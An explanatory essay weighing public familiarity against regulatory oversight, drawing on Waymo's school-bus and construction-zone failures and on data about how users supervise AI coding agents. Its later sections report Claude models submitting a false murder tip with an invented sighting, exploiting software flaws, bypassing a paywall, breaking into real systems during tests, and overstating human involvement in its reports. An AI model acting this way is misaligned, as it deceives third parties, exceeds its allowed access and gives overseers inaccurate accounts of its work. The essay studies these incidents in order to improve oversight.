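Outsiders revealed that Waymo's driverless cars were illegally passing school buses. In 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta passed a school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the incident prompted Austin's school district to check video from its own buses. The district found that Waymos had illegally passed them about 20 times since August. In Atlanta, a television station found at least six cases, according to School Bus Fleet.

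Austin's bus drivers, who encountered Waymos as bystanders during their ordinary work, had not reported any of these violations, even though a car driving past a stop arm is easy to see. They may have been watching the children, or one more illegal pass may not have stood out among those by human drivers. The district found the pattern because it could search recordings from many buses together.

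In a letter to Waymo on 20 November 2025, the Austin school district reported 19 violations, about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). Five came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place, and in one of those five a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving for about four hours each morning and afternoon, when the buses run. Waymo refused, disagreeing with the district's assessment of the risk. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what should make a company suspend service once there is proof that its cars are breaking the law.

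Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December to update their software, but its cars continued to pass school buses illegally. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case on 12 January that the software alone doesn't explain. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus.

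Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, has said that the company is confident its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision. Waymo's cars may be safer, but one stop where several people drove badly can't establish that. A fair comparison would need to count how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered and how many they passed.

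In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents came after Waymo reported the update complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). In Austin's letter, 14 of the 19 violations came before Waymo's assurance, which is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's statement unless the agency is counting many later incidents. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, but citations depend on someone noticing a violation and pursuing it.

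Crash rates would not reveal this fault, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone isn't counted as a crash. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the authorities were alerted by the collision itself, but someone had to look for the bus incidents to find them.

### The freeway ban and the fleet's record

Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. In May 2026, it paused freeway rides nationwide after several of its cars had entered construction zones, then gradually resumed the rides from late July (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In June, it recalled nearly 4,000 cars because they might drive past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

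These measures didn't solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

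Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for cars driving in closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other was for intersections where police or emergency crews direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

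Members of the public noticed some of these faults without special data. Another driver filmed the Waymo that tried to pass the highway patrol. A Bay Area couple said a Waymo had sped through a construction zone with police following it, according to a video accompanying CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Residents could also see Waymos blocking San Francisco streets during a power cut in December 2025, as KQED describes in *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

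But few passengers would ever see a car enter a closed lane. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, or about 26 million a year. If 100 of a year's rides went into a closed freeway lane, someone who took 100 rides that year would have about a 1 in 2,600 chance of being in one of them. Those passengers would have good reason to trust the cars less around roadworks, while everyone else's trust could keep rising. A single witness also can't tell a one-off mistake from a recurring fault, and the DMV acted because the mistakes recurred.

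The ban is compatible with the fleet having about 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, because an average can hide a serious fault in a rare situation, as Koopman has warned. If one mile in every 10,000 were in a construction zone, and Waymo's cars had injury crashes there at 100 times their usual rate, their overall rate would rise by only about 1%.

| | Share of miles | Injury crashes per million miles |
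|---|---|---|
| Everywhere else | 99.99% | 0.67 |
| Construction zones | 0.01% | 67 |
| Whole fleet | 100% | 0.68 |

These cars would be very dangerous to road workers, yet the fleet's average would rise by only 1% and would still be 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. The figures for construction zones are invented and show only that the good record and the DMV's concern can both be justified. The real cars have had no reported collisions or injuries in the closed freeway lanes.

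A ban can also cause harm if it moves people from safer cars into more dangerous ones. A passenger who can no longer take a Waymo on the freeway may go with a human driver instead, who could be more likely to crash even if less likely to enter a closed lane. Nobody yet knows which risk is larger, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. Its record on city streets is some reason to expect good freeway driving, but not to assume the cars can handle a lane closure. According to Sataua, California will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

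## Familiarity and oversight in governing AI deployment

California's officials will decide when Waymo's cars can return to the freeway, and they can demand evidence first. Governments could instead leave such decisions largely to the public. Companies would release a technology gradually, people would get used to it, and officials would step in only if enough people objected.

### The argument for familiarity

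The argument for governing this way has four premises:

1. Using a technology, or living alongside it, changes how much people trust it.
2. Their trust moves closer to what the technology deserves.
3. People can act on what they learn, by refusing to use the technology or by complaining.
4. Mistakes are visible, and people can recover from them.

If all four hold, officials have little to add. Customers will drop bad products, companies will fix them, and acceptance of good ones will grow about as fast as it should.

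The best-known case for deploying AI gradually is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI wants to release a series of increasingly powerful systems so that people can "personally experience the benefits and downsides" while the stakes are still fairly low. The company's *How we think about safety and alignment* adds that if AI improves in small steps, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, and its *Ten years* describes it as one of the company's best decisions, partly because early releases let people "form intuitions" about AI.

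OpenAI lists time to put regulation in place as one benefit of a gradual transition, so its argument for that transition is a poor reason to postpone oversight until people feel comfortable.

"Gradual" can also mean different things. In 2019 OpenAI at first released only a smaller version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and it now thinks it was too cautious. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagrees and argues that the staged release was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. A company can look for harm before each expansion, or it can release a system widely and fix what goes wrong. Both are gradual if each new system is only slightly more powerful than the last, but only the first includes a point at which someone might decide to stop.

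Other writers worry more about the harm caused by waiting. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they appear, because people adapt by trial and error. Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote the RAND report on test miles, and David Groves estimated this harm for driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In nearly all of the many futures they modelled, allowing sales once the cars were 10% safer than human drivers led to fewer deaths than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In some futures the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives.

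Kalra and Groves assume that the cars are 10% safer, and passengers can't find that out by riding. Demonstrating a 10% reduction in deaths would take roughly four times the 11 billion miles that RAND calculated for a 20% reduction. Demanding that proof before release would cause the delay that Kalra and Groves warn about. A regulator could instead let the cars onto the road early and count injuries, which are common enough to expose a bad fleet much sooner. This is an argument against waiting for near-perfection, but it depends on someone counting the injuries.

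### How the premises fare with cars and robots

The studies in Guangzhou found that a first ride changes trust, but as robotaxis have spread, national opinion has not shifted to match. A year without an injury crash is likely even in a much more dangerous fleet, so people can learn little about crash risk from experience. Whether their trust becomes more accurate therefore depends on how much they trusted the cars at first and how safe the cars are. People are better at judging things they see often, such as how much room a car leaves a cyclist.

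Refusing to ride puts little pressure on a dangerous company. If everyone who has an injury crash in a robotaxi quits the service for good, a company whose cars crash as often as human drivers would lose only about three more of every 1,000 regular riders each year than Waymo would. The company could easily mistake that loss for ordinary turnover. News reports can frighten off many more people, but a story about a crash rarely includes the number of miles driven without one.

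Bystanders can't refuse to share the street with robotaxis, whether they are pedestrians or patients in an ambulance stuck behind one. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to stop their vehicles from obstructing emergency crews, calling a vehicle that can't interact safely with them "a danger to the general public". Bystanders can complain, but Austin's bus drivers didn't report the Waymos that illegally passed them.

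All four premises nearly hold when a delivery robot gets stuck on a kerb. This happens often, anyone can see it, a passer-by can free the robot, and residents who get tired of doing so can complain to the city. Public reaction may be a good enough check on faults of that kind, but it is a bad check on a car that enters a closed lane once in several hundred thousand rides, or on a fatal crash, which can't be undone.

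### People who work with AI assistants and agents

AI assistants fail more often than driverless cars crash, so their users have more chances to learn from failures. Users can also often check an answer before acting on it. Familiarity should therefore be a better guide to how much to trust an assistant than how much to trust a driverless car, provided people keep checking.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 occasions when they had used it. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Participants also said they spent less of their effort gathering information and more verifying the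 AI's answers and fitting them into their work.

This looks like complacency, but the survey can't establish that it is. Someone who asks an AI to correct spelling has good reason both to trust it and to think less hard. Researchers would need to know how often the AI was wrong on each task and how serious a mistake would be before calling that person complacent. The survey also measured confidence only once, so it doesn't show that confidence grew with use or that growing confidence reduced thinking. People may also not notice how much they think.

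Records of what users do are better evidence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people supervise Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools, such as editing files or running programs. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, and the user can interrupt it while it works.

| | New users | Experienced users |
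|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

A turn is the work an agent does from the user's instruction until it stops. In the comparison of automatic approval, new users had fewer than 50 previous sessions and experienced users had 750. In the comparison of interruptions, new users had about ten previous sessions.

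Experienced users gave the agent more freedom and also stopped it more often. The Decoder, however, reported that these users "don't intervene much more often". The rate was nearly double, at 9% of turns compared with 5%, but even experienced users left the agent alone in about 91% of turns.

### What more interruptions may mean

A user who approves every action has little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request. Part of the increase in interruptions could therefore come from users switching from approving each action to interrupting instead. But a user can't interrupt an agent they have stopped watching, so the interruptions show that some experienced users were still paying attention.

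Experienced users may also have been paying attention at better moments. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop looking closely at what they approve. Suppose two of an agent's 100 actions would do damage. One user clicks "approve" 100 times without reading and catches neither. Another lets the agent run through the routine steps, watches when it reaches the customer database, and interrupts before the damage. The second user supervises the agent far better despite approving nothing by hand. Moray and Inagaki similarly argued that pilots and plant operators should look less often at whatever rarely goes wrong.

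Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The human in the loop illusion* says users approve 93% of permission requests. That doesn't prove fatigue, since a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% of them were fine. But it does show that users rarely find a reason to refuse, and people in the laboratory stopped noticing failures under that same condition.

Users interrupt agents for different reasons. Anthropic had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Many interruptions therefore had little to do with preventing harm, and Anthropic acknowledges that a higher rate could partly reflect harder tasks.

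Anthropic also can't tell how many harmful actions users let through. Parasuraman and colleagues knew how many malfunctions their simulated aircraft had, so they could calculate the share that people caught. Nobody knows that share for Claude Code, but researchers could estimate it by planting harmless mistakes in an agent's work and comparing how many new and experienced users notice. If they also varied the number of mistakes, they could see whether people trust a worse agent less.

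Comparing new users with experienced ones is also difficult because of who remains in the data. The figures, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These are unusually heavy users, and they don't include people who gave up after a serious early failure. Some of the apparent effect of experience may therefore come from differences between those who stayed and those who left.

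How long people let the agent work alone hints at whether their reliance follows its ability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic suggests that users were building trust and attempting more ambitious work, and it concludes that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle. But if trust closely followed capability, turn length should have jumped when more capable models came out, so the steady rise looks more like habit. This is weak evidence, because users may adopt new models at different times and many things affect how long a turn lasts.

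Data from Anthropic's own staff are more encouraging. From August to December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Well-calibrated users would intervene less as a system improved, but so would complacent users. The success rate also depends on Claude's own judgment of which tasks had succeeded.

In traffic from other companies' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, so they were less involved in the work that was hardest to follow. Complex work isn't always risky, though, and checking every step of a long job is impractical. Anthropic found that Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

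Most of this evidence comes from software engineering, where a user can run a program to see whether it works. A client who asks an AI to draft a contract may not discover a bad clause until years later. Anthropic expects supervision to change more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it.

### Updates, shared faults and harm to outsiders

Someone who has used an AI agent hundreds of times may have mostly used an earlier model. After an update, that experience is useful only as far as the new model behaves like the old one. The name and interface may look the same, so the user has little reason to reassess how much to trust it. Robotaxi passengers have the same problem when the car's software is updated, though the car's surroundings change less than the tasks people give an AI agent.

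Copies of the same software can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 clerks each make a serious mistake on one working day in 1,000, independently of one another. A company then replaces them with 1,000 copies of an AI agent that share a fault, and on one day in 1,000 something triggers it in every copy.

| | Average mistakes per day | Chance of a 250-day year with none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clerks | 1 | practically zero |
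| 1,000 copies of one agent | 1 | 78% |

The agents make as many mistakes on average, but in most years they would make none. Pooling everyone's experience with driverless cars makes rare crashes measurable because each car's miles add new evidence. Pooling experience with the agents adds almost nothing, because the 1,000 copies amount to a single trial each day. To find the fault before it does damage, someone has to search for whatever triggers it.

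Most real faults lie between these extremes. Waymo's cars shared a fault, but they met school buses one at a time, so the violations accumulated steadily instead of all happening on one disastrous day. One good update can also repair every copy of shared software.

The harm may fall on people who have never used the AI. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of an automated test. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model said it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive,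 but had not ruled out submitting forms.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not noticed the tip themselves because it went to spam and never reached investigators. The spam filter prevented harm but also meant that nobody complained.

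The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact", and the police tip supports that, but a false tip that passed the filter could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

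Anthropic had reported more serious incidents earlier in the year, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Two of the affected organisations had not detected the activity.

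These incidents are weak evidence of how often Claude misbehaves for ordinary customers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has instructed the model to attack anything. If that is right, a person could use Claude every day for years without learning whether it behaves dangerously when given such an instruction.

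### What overseers can do that users can't

Anthropic found three of the break-ins by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. These showed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

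No user could have carried out that search. But the company also missed a case on its first attempt, and found the missing records only because an outsider was about to look at them. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who used to head the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed the October disclosures as voluntary and said they showed the need for independent verification, according to Bot Mutiny.

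For cars, NHTSA has required companies to report some failures since 2021. The current order took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies have five days to report a crash of a driverless or Level 2 car if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, or an airbag goes off. They must also report driverless-car crashes after which a vehicle needs towing.

Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the Trump administration kept the order's basic structure but eased some of the reporting duties. Some people had expected a repeal. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports objects that companies can keep three important details confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. Without the version,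 outsiders can't easily tell whether an update made a car worse.

The data have other faults. NHTSA says some companies reported Level 2 systems as driverless ones, and vice versa. The order also doesn't give outsiders the mileage they need to calculate a crash rate. IIHS considers the reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

The legal basis for NHTSA's data collection also needs attention. US agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect information from companies, and they generally can't punish anyone for ignoring a request that lacks it. Early in 2026, NHTSA announced that it would seek a three-year extension of a "currently approved" collection. By May, it was asking to reinstate a "previously approved" one, which suggests that the approval had expired in the meantime.

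Unlike crash reports, independent tests can find a fault before it causes harm. They can also cover situations that passengers rarely encounter, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand around a closed lane. NHTSA plans to identify the driving skills that a driverless system should demonstrate in repeatable tests, according to the Office of Management and Budget's list of planned rules. The plan is only at the public comment stage. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported that the administration was also working on requirements for how the cars behave on the road.

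California already has the power to stop a fleet of driverless cars. Companies need separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to offer the cars to the public, so deployment is gradual and officials decide on each step. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can withdraw a permit, as it did with Cruise, or restrict it, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways but let the company's city service continue.

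The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates human supervision as well as AI systems themselves. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Supervisors must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Most driverless cars come under separate EU vehicle rules. Article 14's requirements were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

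Awareness of automation bias will probably achieve little by itself. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it, and Uber's operator in Tempe had completed three weeks of training. Article 14's duty to build in a way to stop the system is more promising, provided the supervisor has time to use it. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues that such a requirement would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells an agent that is more useful when it can work uninterrupted, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports it.

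### Complacent overseers and the cost of caution

Overseers grow complacent too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the classic account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers had repeatedly found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage. But each shuttle returned safely, and NASA and its contractor gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the people involved had largely followed NASA's rules for reviewing risks.

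The space shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last flight. By the rule of three, 24 safe flights can't rule out a one-in-eight chance of disaster on each. NASA's engineers could examine the damaged seals, so they were much better placed to judge the risk than a robotaxi passenger is. A run of safe outcomes still misled the organisation, much as a lack of reported violations misled Uber's managers.

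Replacing users' judgement with an official's is therefore not enough. Overseers also need a way to check whether they are still noticing faults. In the laboratory, people checked an automated aid more carefully after they had seen it fail, and a regulator could use the same method by planting known faults in a sample of records and counting how many its staff find. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic tested its new safeguards against the cases it disclosed in October, and the safeguards blocked all of them. That check is useful, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and a harder test would use cases that someone else had chosen.

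It also helps to have more than one organisation monitoring the cars. A safety office can get used to a fault over several years, while a newcomer may question it. Austin's school district, which had no part in approving Waymo's cars, found that they were repeatedly passing school buses illegally.

Oversight can also lead to injuries and deaths. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 17 million a month. If regulators had stopped the whole fleet for a month and human drivers had covered the same miles, Waymo's figures imply about 50 more injury crashes. The official who ordered the halt might never hear about these crashes, because nobody would connect them with the decision, but a crash the official failed to prevent could be on the news that night. This gives regulators an incentive to be more cautious than the evidence warrants.

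Oversight also provides the data for that calculation. If a company doesn't publish its mileage, nobody outside it knows whether its cars are safer than human drivers, so nobody can work out how much harm suspending it would do. A company with a good record can therefore benefit from publishing it. Regulators can also limit the harm by restricting only what has gone wrong, as California did.

### What familiarity contributes

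Ordinary people still find faults that no one has thought to look for, as some did with Waymo's cars around roadworks. Overseers can make use of what these people find only if reporting is easy for those who have no account with the company, such as a bus driver or a police department that finds a strange message in its spam folder. Someone also has to search for similar cases when a report comes in, instead of waiting for enough complaints to build up.

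People who use AI systems daily are especially good at finding common faults. A programmer who has watched an agent make the same mistake 20 times knows where to look for it. Experienced users of Claude Code may well have gained this kind of knowledge, and developers can use it to improve the next version, much as OpenAI hopes.

Familiarity can also relieve unfounded fear. For example, a first robotaxi ride may calm a nervous passenger. A regulator can help by establishing that the fleet is safe before companies offer free rides to hesitant people, because once people feel comfortable, they have less reason to ask for evidence of safety.

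The public doesn't seem to want comfort with self-driving vehicles to replace oversight. In a January 2026 Consumer Reports survey, 89% of Americans said companies should have to report to regulators collisions and other dangerous incidents involving their self-driving vehicles. The survey doesn't show whether regular riders agree.

Experience also matters for consent. Even a perfect safety record wouldn't settle whether residents want delivery robots on a narrow pavement, or whether a town should accept fewer driving jobs in return for fewer crashes. People can answer such questions better after living with the machines, which a pilot scheme lets them do. But a passenger who orders a robotaxi consents only for themselves. The pedestrians it passes have a say only if someone asks them, for example at a public hearing before the city allows more robotaxis.
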